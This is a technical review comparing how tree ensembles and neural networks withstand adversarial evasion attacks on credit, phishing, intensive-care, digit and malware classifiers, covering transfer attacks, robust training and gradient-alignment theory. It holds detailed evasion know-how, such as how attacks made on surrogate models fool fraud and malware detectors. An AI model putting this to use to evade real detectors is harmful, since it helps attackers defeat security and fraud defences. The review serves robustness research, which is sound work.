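Djilani and colleagues attacked every model with CAA, which combines a gradient attack with a genetic search and counts an altered row as a success only if it is valid. They measured recall on the positive class (unpaid loans, phishing pages and patients who died). Each cell lists recall before the attack, recall after it, and the share of the original recall that remained.

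| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% (15%) | 97.4% → 16.3% (17%) | 80.4% → 35.7% (44%) |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% (43%) | 95.9% → 48.3% (50%) | 49.3% → 11.0% (22%) |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% (80%) | 93.3% → 56.9% (61%) | 77.6% → 63.6% (82%) |
| RLN | 68.1% → 0.0% (0%) | 94.4% → 10.6% (11%) | 77.5% → 60.9% (79%) |
| TabNet | 67.5% → 0.3% (0%) | 93.4% → 9.1% (10%) | 79.7% → 5.5% (7%) |
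| TabTransformer | 70.2% → 5.6% (8%) | 93.6% → 8.3% (9%) | 75.5% → 46.0% (61%) |
| VIME | 67.1% → 2.8% (4%) | 92.5% → 47.1% (51%) | 72.3% → 50.3% (70%) |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% (15%) | 97.1% → 25.2% (26%) | 70.7% → 30.8% (44%) |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% (17%) | 96.7% → 20.2% (21%) | 75.5% → 30.5% (40%) |

The forest kept more of its recall than XGBoost on the credit and phishing data, but only half as much as XGBoost on the intensive-care data. The networks varied even more. STG kept the largest share on every dataset, while RLN lost all its recall on credit and came second on intensive care. Both tree models beat four of the five ordinary networks on credit, but four of the five beat both tree models on intensive care.

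The foundation models did about as well as XGBoost on the credit and intensive-care data and somewhat better on phishing. They used at most 10,000 records, whereas the credit training set has about 915,000, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference between them and the other models.

#### What recall leaves out

Recall doesn't account for false alarms, and it depends on the threshold at which a model classifies a record as positive. If an attack lowers a phishing page's score from 0.7 to 0.4, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 will miss the page, while one with a threshold of 0.35 will still catch it but raise more false alarms on harmless pages.

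This matters most for the forest on the intensive-care data. Before any attack, it identified 49.3% of the deaths, compared with 80.4% for XGBoost. Yet it had the highest Matthews correlation coefficient of the nine models, a measure that also accounts for false alarms. The forest apparently separated the patients who died from those who survived at least as well as XGBoost did, but predicted death less often. With a lower threshold, it would have identified more of the deaths before the attack and probably after it too, so its low recall is weak evidence that forests are fragile on this kind of data.

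#### Unequal attacks

CAA was also weaker against the trees because its gradient stage doesn't work on them, leaving only the genetic search. Simonetto and colleagues, who introduced the attack, found that using both stages lowered a network's accuracy by up to 21.9 percentage points more than the search alone. In the 2025 comparison, XGBoost led TabNet by about 30 points on the intensive-care data. Its other leads over ordinary networks were at most about 10 points, so the missing gradient stage could account for all of them. Most of the forest's leads are larger than 21.9 points.

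On the credit data, however, there is direct evidence that the forest's 27.5% recall under direct attack overstates its robustness. When Djilani and colleagues gave the forest the altered records they had made to fool VIME, its recall fell to 6.5%. The same records left XGBoost at 10.2%. Judged by each model's lowest figure, the forest was no more robust than XGBoost, keeping about 10% of its original recall while XGBoost kept 15%.

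A longer search might lower other figures too. On the phishing data, recall for both foundation models more than halved when the genetic search ran for 200 rounds instead of 50. The main comparison used 100 rounds. This search was the only attack used on the trees, so their results are especially likely to depend on how long it runs.

STG's lead over the trees is more convincing, because STG was attacked in both stages and still kept more of its recall. But Djilani and colleagues tested only one trained version of each model. The five repetitions varied only the attack's random choices, so they don't show how much a second STG network would differ from the first.

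Another benchmark, *TabAttackBench* (2025), compares attacks on tabular data by how often they succeed and how noticeable their changes are. It helps with choosing an attack, but its main purpose is not to show which kind of model is safest.

### Does robust training change the order?

Early attempts to harden trees had mixed results. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked all the training images of 2s and 6s by changing up to 10 pixels in each, added the altered images to the training data, and retrained the boosted trees. After 60 rounds, fooling the model took a median of 30 pixel changes, about twice the figure for the polytope machine. But the L1, L2 and L∞ distances needed to fool it were shorter than before, so the trees had become easier to fool with many small changes.

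In a later version, Kantchelian and colleagues added new attacked images before training each tree. Chen and colleagues think this failed to improve the other distances because the first few trees had not learned from the attacked images and remained a weak point in the finished ensemble. Their method changes how every tree, including the first, picks its thresholds. It scores each possible threshold by the worst of four cases: the attacker leaves the nearby records alone, pushes them all left, pushes them all right, or makes them swap sides.

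The paper illustrates the idea with ten points and two possible splits. The first split gets eight points right, but every point is so close to the line that an attacker could push it across, leaving none right. The second gets only seven right, but an attacker with the same budget can't push any of those seven across. Ordinary training produces the first split, and robust training produces the second.

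Andriushchenko and Hein tested these approaches alongside their own, which trains each new tree to lower the certified bound. The results for the 2s and 6s, with a budget of 0.3, were as follows:

| Training of the boosted trees | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4% | 89.6% |
| On attacked images | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Worst-case thresholds (Chen and colleagues) | 0.5% | 6.9% |
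| Lowering the certified bound (Andriushchenko and Hein) | 0.7% | 3.8% |

The last method had the lowest robust error on all eight two-class datasets tested, though the gains were sometimes much smaller. On the diabetes data, for example, it reduced robust error from 55.2% to 35.7%, while clean error rose from 22.7% to 27.3%. On a task with two kinds of traffic sign, the two older methods made the trees less robust than ordinary training did.

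Robust training can reverse the ranking of networks on tabular data. Djilani and colleagues trained the five ordinary networks on attacked records. They kept the foundation models' weights fixed and instead replaced records in the context with attacked versions that kept their correct labels. The table gives recall under CAA before and after robust training.

| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
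|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 52.6% → 13.4% | 56.9% → 89.8% | 63.6% → 45.1% |
| RLN | 0.0% → 63.0% | 10.6% → 52.3% | 60.9% → 66.6% |
| TabNet | 0.3% → 0.0% | 9.1% → 91.8% | 5.5% → 58.5% |
| TabTransformer | 5.6% → 69.9% | 8.3% → 52.9% | 46.0% → 65.2% |
| VIME | 2.8% → 10.2% | 47.1% → 67.8% | 50.3% → 52.3% |
| TabPFNv2 | 9.0% → 41.2% | 25.2% → 69.4% | 30.8% → 51.5% |
| TabICL | 10.2% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 75.6% | 30.5% → 54.7% |

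On the credit data, TabTransformer and RLN rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top, while STG fell from first place to fifth of seven. STG's recall without an attack also dropped, from 66.0% to 16.7%, so the training had damaged the model itself. After the training, TabNet caught no unpaid loans, even without an attack. On the intensive-care data, TabNet's recall without an attack rose from 79.7% to 98.4%, probably because it now predicted death for many more patients. Its higher recall under attack may therefore have come with many more false alarms.

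The gains for the foundation models also depended on the attack used in training. Under CAA, TabPFNv2 kept 41.2% recall on the credit dataset when its context was built from CAA examples, but only 14.7% when the examples came from the gradient stage alone. An attack that differs from CAA might therefore exploit weaknesses that training on CAA examples did not remove.

Djilani and colleagues did not include robustly trained trees in this comparison, and Chen and colleagues did not test networks. There is good evidence that robust training helps both trees and networks, but these studies don't show which would be more robust on tabular data if both were trained this way.

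### Are trees or networks safer?

Neither claim holds as a general rule. The digit benchmark is the best evidence that networks are safer, but its distances for the network are only upper bounds, and much of the trees' weakness may come from thresholds that robust training can move. On the credit data, four of the five ordinary networks lost more than 90% of their recall. STG beat both tree models on all three tabular datasets, which supports choosing that network over them when none of the models has had robust training. It doesn't support choosing networks in general, since TabNet kept less of its recall than either tree model on all three datasets.

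The case for trees is weaker. Their best tabular results come from an attack that was missing one of its two stages, and on the credit data the forest's advantage disappeared when it was tested on records made to fool another model. Even this incomplete attack cut XGBoost's recall by more than half on every dataset. A bank that uses XGBoost to detect fraud therefore has no good reason to assume that the model's lack of a gradient protects it.

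The specific architecture and training matter more than the family in choosing a model. On the credit dataset, the share of recall that ordinarily trained models kept under attack ranged from 0% for RLN to 80% for STG, both of which are neural networks. Robust training raised RLN's recall under attack from 0% to 63%, a larger change than any gap between the trees and the networks in the original comparison.

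## Why does an attack's success depend on the model it was made for?

Djilani and colleagues altered credit records to fool one model, then tested them on a random forest. The forest's recall fell from 64.6% to 6.5% on records altered to fool the VIME network, but only to 55.4% on those altered to fool STG. The attack method and the target were the same, so the difference comes from the source model. Part of the reason is that STG was hard to fool, so few of the records altered to fool it succeeded. But RLN and TabNet were both easy to fool, and the forest's recall still differed, at 7.8% on RLN's records and 28.1% on TabNet's.

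### Size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues explain such differences with the same straight-line approximation that leads to FGSM. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the gradient of the source's loss. The attacker chooses a change δ to raise the source's loss, but success depends on the target's loss, which changes by about:

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

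With an L2 budget, the best attack on the source is a step of length ε in the direction of ĝ. The target's loss then rises by about:

ε × (length of g) × (cosine of the angle between g and ĝ)

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A direct attack has a cosine of 1, because the source is the target. The formula contains two of the three factors in Demontis and colleagues' account, and they add a third:

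| Factor | What it measures | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | How far a small change can raise the target's loss | The target |
| Gradient alignment | What share of that rise an attack on the source achieves | Both models |
| Variability of the loss | How much the source's loss changes when it is retrained on new data | The source |

The variability of the source's loss matters because an attack moves the input towards a nearby peak in that loss. In a complex model, the peak may be an accident of the training sample, and a target trained on other data may have no peak there. Demontis and colleagues measure variability by training the source on ten different samples and computing the variance of its loss at the attacked input. Suppose three retrained copies have losses of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 at one input, and 0.2, 2.0 and 3.8 at another. The average is 2.0 for both inputs, but the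 variance is about 0.007 for the first and 2.16 for the second. An attack is much less likely to transfer at the second input.

Success also depends on how far the attack moves the input. Suppose the source model marks payments as fraud when a feature is above 0.35, and the target model does so above 0.33. An attack that starts at 0.40 and stops as soon as it fools the source ends just below 0.35, where the target still marks the payment as fraud. An attack that uses a full budget of 0.10 reaches 0.30 and fools both. Demontis and colleagues therefore make the source as confident as possible in its wrong answer, rather than looking for the smallest change that fools it.

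### The formula for FGSM

FGSM moves each feature by ε in the direction given by the sign of the source's gradient, so the target's loss rises by about:

ε × [sign(ĝ₁)g₁ + sign(ĝ₂)g₂ + … + sign(ĝₙ)gₙ]

An attack made on a source model raises the target's loss by at most ε times the L1 norm of the target's gradient, which is the rise from a direct attack. It reaches this maximum when the source's gradient has the same sign as the target's for every feature that affects the target.

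Suppose the target's gradient is (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and the signs of the source's gradient are (+, +, +). The transferred attack raises the target's loss by ε(0.6 − 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4ε. An attack made for the target would raise it by ε(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 1.0ε, so the transferred attack achieves 40% of the possible rise.

That source has two of the three signs right, but the number of correct signs alone doesn't determine whether the attack works. A wrong sign weakens the attack more when the target relies heavily on that feature. A source with signs (−, −, +) also has two right, but its attack changes the target's loss by ε(−0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = −0.2ε. The loss falls, so the target becomes slightly more confident in the correct answer.

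### Why gradient size doesn't rank model families

Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing model families by gradient size, although larger gradients allow larger rises in the loss. Gradient size depends on a model's complexity, which each learning algorithm controls with its own settings, such as the number of neurons in a network or the penalty on large weights in a support vector machine. In their experiments on digits, a logistic regression model had the largest gradients, but a direct attack with an L2 budget of 1 fooled it on 89% of images, compared with 96% for a linear support vector machine and 100% for a ridge classifier (a linear model that fits its scores to −1 for one class and +1 for the other).

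The size of a model's gradient also depends on the scale of its scores. FGSM fools the logistic regression model with weights (2, −1, 0.5) at ε = 0.2 when its score is 0.7. Multiplying every weight by 10 raises the score to 7 and never changes an answer. Demontis and colleagues' loss is the score with its sign set so that it rises as the model moves towards an error, so the gradient also becomes 10 times as large. But the score now has 10 times as far to fall, so the attack still needs ε = 0.2. Because different algorithms produce scores on different scales, a larger gradient may not indicate how close the model is to a mistake.

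They place the same restriction on variability, which is also measured in units of loss. Alignment avoids the problem because the cosine doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths.

### What the experiments found

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware. For the digits, they trained each target on 5,900 images and each source on 5,900 others, without querying the target to label them. They also trained some sources on a fifth as many images. They attacked 1,000 test images and repeated everything ten times.

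The source models were linear and kernel support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, and neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. Each came in a complex version and a simple one, which had a stronger penalty on large weights or a similar restriction. The targets were the same ten types of model and two random forests of 30 trees. The table gives the average error over all 12 targets for attacks with an L2 budget of 2.

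| Source model | Complex, 1,180 images | Simple, 1,180 images | Complex, 5,900 images | Simple, 5,900 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 41% | 64% | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 51% | 57% | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 18% | 39% | 21% | 43% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 57% | 64% | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 55% | 58% | 56% | 66% |

Attacks made on the simple version of a model transferred better than those made on the complex version in all ten comparisons. More training data did not reliably improve transfer, and it made the complex linear support vector machine a much worse source of transferable attacks. An attacker with 1,180 images and a simple model could do more damage than one with five times the data and a complex model.

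Simple models were also harder to attack directly. Under a direct attack with a budget of 1, the complex linear support vector machine had a 96% error rate and the simple one had 19%, although their error rates without an attack were almost equal. A simple model is therefore a better choice both for a defender to deploy and for an attacker to use in creating attacks on other models.

Alignment helps to explain the results in the table. The average alignment between two complex linear support vector machines, trained with identical settings on different images, was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 for two simple ones. A simple neural network had an alignment of 0.81 with the simple linear support vector machine, so a source model from another family can be a much better match than a complex model from the same family.

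Across all pairs of differentiable models, alignment correlated at 0.91 with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under a direct attack. On the malware data, the correlation was 0.69. Both correlations are strong, but the pairs are not independent, because each model appears in many of them. The correlations also don't show whether alignment causes transfer or whether simpler models happen to have both. *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) tested this by training networks to have dissimilar gradients, and attacks then transferred less between them. This is better evidence that alignment itself matters, at least for neural networks.

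Later work partly supports the advice to use simple source models. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) adjusted how strongly two image networks were biased towards simple patterns, and used each to attack the other. The strongest bias produced the most effective attacks in both directions, although one intermediate setting broke the trend. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) transferred attacks to language models that classify network traffic. In eight tests, attacks made on logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, and those made on XGBoost 50.1%. A linear source can therefore match boosted trees, but this supports the advice less strongly because Demontis and colleagues compared complexity only within a learning algorithm.

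### How an attack fools a tree with no gradient

The formula fails when the target is a tree. The tree's gradient is zero, so the predicted rise in its loss is zero whichever source the attacker uses. The cosine is undefined, because computing it means dividing by the length of the target's gradient. Yet attacks from every source, with an L2 budget of 1, raised the forests' error rate on the digits from 2% to 42–54%.

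Demontis and colleagues examined the trees to find out why. One tree predicted 8 if a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1, was above 0.002, and 9 otherwise. An attack raised the pixel from 0 to 0.028, which crossed the threshold and changed the prediction from 9 to 8. A threshold can be this close to black because training picks thresholds from values that occur in the data.

Suppose an attacker wants to fool the fraud detector with a single threshold at 0.35 and trains a source model, a logistic regression, on similar payments. The source model learns that higher values suggest fraud, so FGSM lowers the feature. For a payment at 0.40, a budget of 0.04 lowers the value to 0.36 and leaves the tree's prediction unchanged, while a budget of 0.06 lowers it to 0.34 and fools the tree. The second attack works because the source model gives the right direction and the budget covers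 the distance to the threshold.

An alignment measure for trees would have to use changes over a distance similar to the budget, as ZOO's wider probe does for the fraud detector. Demontis and colleagues left the forests out of their alignment measurements, so their correlations provide no evidence about trees.

#### Digits against malware

The forests were easy to attack on the digits but much harder to attack on the malware data. Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference to the norm. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel a little. A budget of 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels moves each by about 0.036, 18 times the threshold of 0.002. The attack is therefore likely to cross at least one threshold on every path through a tree.

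With two classes of similar size, a forest that gave almost every altered image the same label would also have an error rate near 50%. Faint marks across a black background might cause this, but Demontis and colleagues don't report the errors for each class.

In the malware attack, each app had 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests, and the attacker could add up to 30 of them but not remove any. Under this L1 limit, the attacker changes the features with the largest gradients in the source model. These are at most 0.6% of all features, so many trees may not test any of them, and their votes stay the same. The forests missed about 5% of the malicious apps without an attack, and no source model raised that above 15%, even with 30 added features. Against the complex linear support vector machine, one source model got 99% of the malicious apps past.

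The two experiments differed in more than the norm. The malware features were binary, and the attacker could change them in only one direction. An L1 attack on the digits would have separated the effect of the norm from the effects of these constraints. Attacks that change few features can also fool trees, as Kantchelian and colleagues showed by fooling boosted trees with changes to as few as eight pixels. Their attack chose those pixels by examining the trees, whereas a transfer attack chooses the features that matter most to the source model. The forests may therefore have done well on malware as much because the attack chose features poorly as because it changed few of them.

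### Do models share useful features?

Gradient alignment describes when attacks transfer, but it doesn't explain why separately trained models should have similar gradients. *RobustBlack* lists ten theories of transfer and the experiments behind them. The targets it lists are all neural networks, so any claim that one of these theories also covers trees needs separate evidence.

One theory is that models rely on the same features. Some patterns in the data predict the correct class but are too faint for people to notice, and an attack that alters them can fool any model that has learned to use them.

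Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe how an attack's success could depend on the way a network represents features. A network often represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Changing one feature then affects the values the network computes for others, and an attacker can combine many such effects. If two networks arrange their features in the same way, the same attack should work on both.

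One experiment used an artificial task in which networks had to represent classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, for example seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. Correlations that linked all the classes made the arrangements nearly identical, and 98% of attacks transferred. When the layer had a dimension for every class, none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example.

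This is strong evidence that shared features can cause transfer, because the experiment controlled how similar the networks were. But the transfer rates come from very small networks, and Stevinson and colleagues say that overlapping features are sufficient but not necessary to cause vulnerability. The mechanism doesn't cover trees, which have no hidden layer to compress features into. A tree and a network might still use the same columns of a table, but the experiment didn't test that.

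*Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that robust networks, trained on attacked images, rely on meaningful features that many models share, so attacks made on them should transfer broadly. *RobustBlack* found that attacks made on a robust network instead of an ordinary one succeeded about 6 percentage points more often against robust targets, but about 35 points less often against an ordinary network. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image models by robustness and found no consistent link between a model's robustness and how well attacks made on it transferred to the other defended models.

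Similarity between the two models explains these results better than the robustness of the source model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measured how much pairs of networks overlap in the parts of an image where they are sensitive to changes. The overlap was near zero between ordinary networks, and between ordinary and robust ones, but consistently positive between robust networks. Attack transfer followed the same pattern. This fits the idea of shared features, but again the evidence covers only neural networks.

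### Do models have similar decision boundaries?

Two models trained on similar data may have similar decision boundaries between classes, so a change that moves an input across one model's boundary would also move it across the other's. This theory can cover trees without adjustment, because a tree has a decision boundary even though it has no useful gradient.

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) gives the similarity of models' decision boundaries as a reason for transferring attacks from a convolutional network to a random forest. It cites this similarity only as a general tendency, and a successful transfer would not confirm it. A forest with a threshold at 0.002 can fail because its boundary is very close to the input, even if the source model's boundary is somewhere quite different. A proper test would measure how far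 an input has to move in the attack's direction to cross each model's boundary.

If models trained on similar data learn similar decision boundaries, attacks should transfer better between models that share training data. Djilani and colleagues tested this on tabular foundation models by making attacks on copies of the target model that had different labelled records as context. Other records from the same population worked about as well as the target's own on the intensive-care data, and better on the credit data. An attacker may therefore need the same kind of data but not the target's own records.

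Architecture also matters, but how much can depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared detectors that shared a backbone (the main network a detector is built on) with detectors that shared training data. Sharing a backbone affected transfer more for one attack, while sharing pretraining and training data affected it more for another. So a single measure of how similar two models are can't predict how well every attack will transfer between them. The study covered only neural detectors and did not measure their gradients.

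### Do attacks overfit to their source?

An attack can also exploit quirks found only in the source model. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made attacks on one image network, ResNet-50 (the source), and tried them on another, VGG-16 (the target). A single FGSM step fooled the source on 49.2% of images and the target on 54.6%. Ten smaller steps fooled the source on 99.6% but the target on only 36.5%.

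Taking repeated steps does not by itself make an attack transfer poorly. When each step also kept some of the direction of earlier steps, success against VGG-16 rose to 57.9%. An attack that looks for inputs where the loss stays high even after further small changes reached 87.8%. Both attacks still fooled the source model 99.9% of the time. This suggests that ordinary repeated steps lead to narrow peaks in the source model's loss that other models lack, which fits Demontis and colleagues' argument about variability.

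Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, kept the attack the same but briefly retrained the source model to match the outputs of a second network. For ResNet-50, this cut the average gradient length at attacked inputs from 0.453 to 0.171, a sign of a smoother loss, and attacks made on the retrained model transferred better. These attacks also made more use of broad patterns in the image, which different networks tend to learn in similar ways. The experiment therefore supports both overfitting and shared features as explanations, but can't show how much each contributes.

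The evidence on overfitting is much weaker for trees. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that FGSM did better than PGD when they transferred malware attacks from a neural network to a random forest, and they attribute this to PGD overfitting to the neural network. But PGD's changes were also about 21% smaller in L2, and smaller changes may cross fewer of the forest's thresholds, so PGD could have done worse even without overfitting.

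## What happens when attacks made for one family are tried on another?

Papers usually report transfer attacks in a table with a row for each source model and a column for each target. Each cell shows how the target performed on inputs altered to fool the source. The diagonal cells show direct attacks, where the source and target are the same model.

Each row shows how well different targets perform on the same altered inputs, though some targets may have made more errors than others before the attack. Each column shows which sources produce the most damaging attacks on one target, but comparing sources this way is fair only if their attacks changed the inputs by similar amounts and fooled their own source models about equally often.

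### The first broad comparison

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues tabulated how well attacks made for one model worked on others, using images of handwritten digits. The sources were a convolutional network, softmax regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. The targets were the same five models and a vote among them. The vote was not used as a source because no attack had been designed for it.

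The decision tree was the most vulnerable target, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the altered images, depending on which model the images were made for. The network was the least vulnerable, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. Voting gave only partial protection, since the vote misclassified 44.14% of the images made for softmax regression.

The rows of this table are not comparable, because the attack on the tree changed the images by only 1.05% in L1, compared with 11.5% for most of the others, and Papernot and colleagues could not adjust the size of that change. If few of the images made to fool the tree also fooled another model, the reason may be that they were so close to the originals.

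Comparing targets within one row avoids this problem. On images made for softmax regression, the support vector machine was wrong 91.43% of the time and the tree 87.42%, while the network's error rate was at most 38.27%. The tree's poor result is weaker evidence about random forests and boosted trees.

Papernot and colleagues trained softmax regression models to imitate Amazon's and Google's commercial classifiers, using 800 queries for each. Attacks made on these models fooled Amazon's classifier on 96.19% of images and Google's on 88.94%.

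### Which sources do the most damage?

Djilani and colleagues produced a larger table in 2025. They altered records to fool each of nine models, then tried those records on the other eight. The excerpt below gives recall percentages on the credit data for six of the target models. A low number means the attack worked, and bold type marks the direct attacks.

| Source | RLN | STG | VIME | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 |
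|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.1 | 66.0 | 67.1 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 59.6 |
| RLN | **0.0** | 63.7 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 11.8 | 19.9 |
| STG | 58.0 | **52.6** | 56.4 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 52.1 |
| TabNet | 12.3 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 28.1 | 24.2 | 30.1 |
| TabTransformer | 8.4 | 59.8 | 20.5 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 11.7 |
| VIME | 7.6 | 62.1 | **2.8** | 6.5 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| Random forest | 40.3 | 63.8 | 53.4 | **27.5** | 42.1 | 34.6 |
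| XGBoost | 30.3 | 63.8 | 50.7 | 39.2 | **10.3** | 28.8 |
| TabPFNv2 | 24.7 | 65.0 | 47.5 | 30.8 | 32.7 | **9.2** |
| TabICL | 32.9 | 65.0 | 55.5 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 26.0 |

Records made to attack three of the networks (TabTransformer, RLN and VIME) damaged the random forest more than the direct attack on it did. An attacker with no access to the forest could therefore have used these records to do it more harm than a direct attack would. The records made for VIME also damaged XGBoost as much as the direct attack on it did.

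Attacks made on the tree models did much less damage to the networks than the reverse. Records made to fool VIME left XGBoost with 10.2% recall, but records made to fool XGBoost left VIME with 50.7%. The direct attack on XGBoost had cut its recall to 10.3%, but most of the records that fooled XGBoost didn't fool VIME.

The attack method may explain this. On the credit data, CAA's gradient steps alone cut RLN's recall to 0.2% and VIME's to 3.6%, so nearly all the altered records made for these two models came from that stage. The gradient steps push the loss as high as the budget allows. All the records made for the tree models came from the genetic search. Because that search selects for small changes, it tends to stop just past a tree's threshold, where another model's prediction may not change.

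If so, the trees were poor sources because of the attack and not because of anything they had learned. Running only the genetic search on VIME and RLN would test this, because their records should transfer less well if the explanation is right. The phishing results are some evidence against it. The gradient steps worked well on TabNet there, reducing its recall from 93.4% to 17.9%, but XGBoost still had 77.9% recall on the records made against TabNet.

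Attacks transferred poorly both from STG to other models and from other models to STG. On the credit data, adversarial records made for other models lowered STG's recall from 66.0% to 59.8% at worst.

### Does it help to attack a model of the same family?

On the credit data, records made to attack one tree model were poor at fooling the other. Those made to attack the forest left XGBoost with 42.1% recall, and those made to attack XGBoost left the forest with 39.2%. In both cases, records from every other source except STG lowered recall further. On the phishing data, however, records made to attack one tree model fooled the other about as well as records made to attack a typical network.

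To measure transfer within a family, Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 digit images and tried each model's altered images on the other four. Attacks on one softmax regression model fooled the others more than 94% of the time, and for neural networks the rate was at least 49%. Attacks transferred less often within the support vector machine, tree and nearest-neighbour families.

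They suggest that trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers did well because they are not differentiable. For trees, the small size of the changes explains this equally well. The attack changes a few pixels just enough to reach another leaf, and a tree trained on different images has its thresholds in different places.

Source and target were most alike when Djilani and colleagues made attacks on copies of foundation models, since the copies differed from the targets only in their context records. On the credit data, TabPFNv2's recall was 46.0% under attacks made on a copy with a tenth of its context, 32.6% when the copy had other records from the same population, and 9.2% when it had the target's own context, which makes the attack direct. The paper's text describes the other records as more effective than the target's own on this dataset, which contradicts its figures. On the intensive-care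 data, the target's own context mattered less, with 35.4% recall under attacks made with other records and 30.8% under the direct attack.

### Are random forests or boosted trees easier to fool?

Whether the forest or XGBoost holds up better depends on the source, the model the attack was made for. On the credit data, the forest had lower recall than XGBoost when the source was RLN (7.8% against 11.8%) and higher recall when it was TabNet (28.1% against 24.2%). The forest's recall was about three points lower before the attacks, so it is fairer to compare the share of original recall each model kept. The forest kept 12% and XGBoost 17% under RLN's attack, and 43% and 36% under TabNet's. With STG or either foundation model as the source, the two were within half a percentage point of each other.

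The other two datasets give different answers again:

| Source | Phishing, forest | Phishing, XGBoost | Intensive care, forest | Intensive care, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.9 | 97.4 | 49.3 | 80.4 |
| RLN | 76.3 | 57.0 | 46.9 | 70.7 |
| STG | 78.4 | 77.4 | 47.2 | 73.2 |
| TabNet | 87.5 | 77.9 | 11.9 | 67.4 |
| TabTransformer | 79.9 | 46.6 | 39.6 | 60.8 |
| VIME | 80.5 | 72.9 | 42.6 | 66.5 |
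| TabPFNv2 | 82.2 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 57.3 |
| TabICL | 86.5 | 61.3 | 27.7 | 56.7 |
| Direct attack | 48.3 | 16.3 | 11.0 | 35.7 |

On the phishing data, the forest did better than XGBoost against attacks from every one of these source models, although the difference was tiny for STG. On the intensive-care data, the forest kept a larger share of its recall against four of the sources, and XGBoost did against the other three. The direct attack did the most damage to both tree models on these two datasets, so a transfer attack revealed a much greater weakness than the direct attack only on the credit data.

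On the intensive-care data, the records made to attack TabNet cut the forest's recall from 49.3% to 11.9%, almost as low as the direct attack did, but barely affected most of the networks. RLN's recall, for example, fell from 77.5% to 76.0%. The forest predicted few deaths even without an attack, so a small drop in its scores may have been enough to make it miss many of those it had predicted correctly.

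Mathov, Levy and colleagues had already found that the ranking of tree models by vulnerability changes with the data (*Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, 2020). They made their attacks on a neural network that first converts each record into a short list of numbers, then tried them on the tree models. The attacks altered only two to five columns per record on average, and none that an attacker could not change in real life, such as a patient's blood type.

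They also ran a version of the attack that picks columns by how much the target relies on them. This version needs information from inside the target, so it is not purely a transfer attack. Each cell below gives the ordinary attack's success rate first and the adjusted attack's second.

| Dataset | LightGBM | Random forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 38.3%, 44.3% | 35.9%, 42.2% | 38.2%, 47.5% |
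| Intensive care | 27.0%, 36.3% | 20.4%, 36.3% | 23.6%, 60.5% |
| Airbnb prices | 14.4%, 29.8% | 18.8%, 32.9% | 21.4%, 31.5% |

LightGBM was the easiest of the three to fool on the intensive-care data and the hardest on the Airbnb data. Airbnb prices are numbers, not classes, so an attack on that data succeeds if it makes the prediction wrong by more than a set amount. The ordinary attack fooled the source network on at least 94% of records in every dataset, so most of its successes did not carry over to the trees.

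The adjusted attack did better in all nine cases. When an attacker can change only a few columns, an attack may fail on a tree because the columns selected using the source model are ones the tree doesn't use. This supports the idea that the random forests in Demontis and colleagues' malware experiment resisted the attack partly because the features to change were poorly chosen.

### Trees and networks under the same attack

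Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, tried attacks made for one neural network on four tree-based models and two other networks. The models had to spot anomalies in records of electric-car charging sessions and in sensor readings from a simulated clean room. The attacks changed only numeric features and kept them within valid ranges.

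The table shows the share of anomalies each model caught before and after an attack with a budget of 0.31. The attack is a repeated form of FGSM in which each step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps.

| Target | Charging sessions | Clean-room sensors |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 92.1% → 68.5% | 97.8% → 85.1% |
| LightGBM | 89.2% → 65.5% | 96.3% → 85.1% |
| Random forest | 91.0% → 67.7% | 95.5% → 84.3% |
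| XGBoost | 90.8% → 68.0% | 97.0% → 81.3% |
| First network (MLP) | 92.7% → 77.6% | 58.2% → 56.0% |
| Second network (DNN) | 72.5% → 60.0% | 47.8% → 47.0% |

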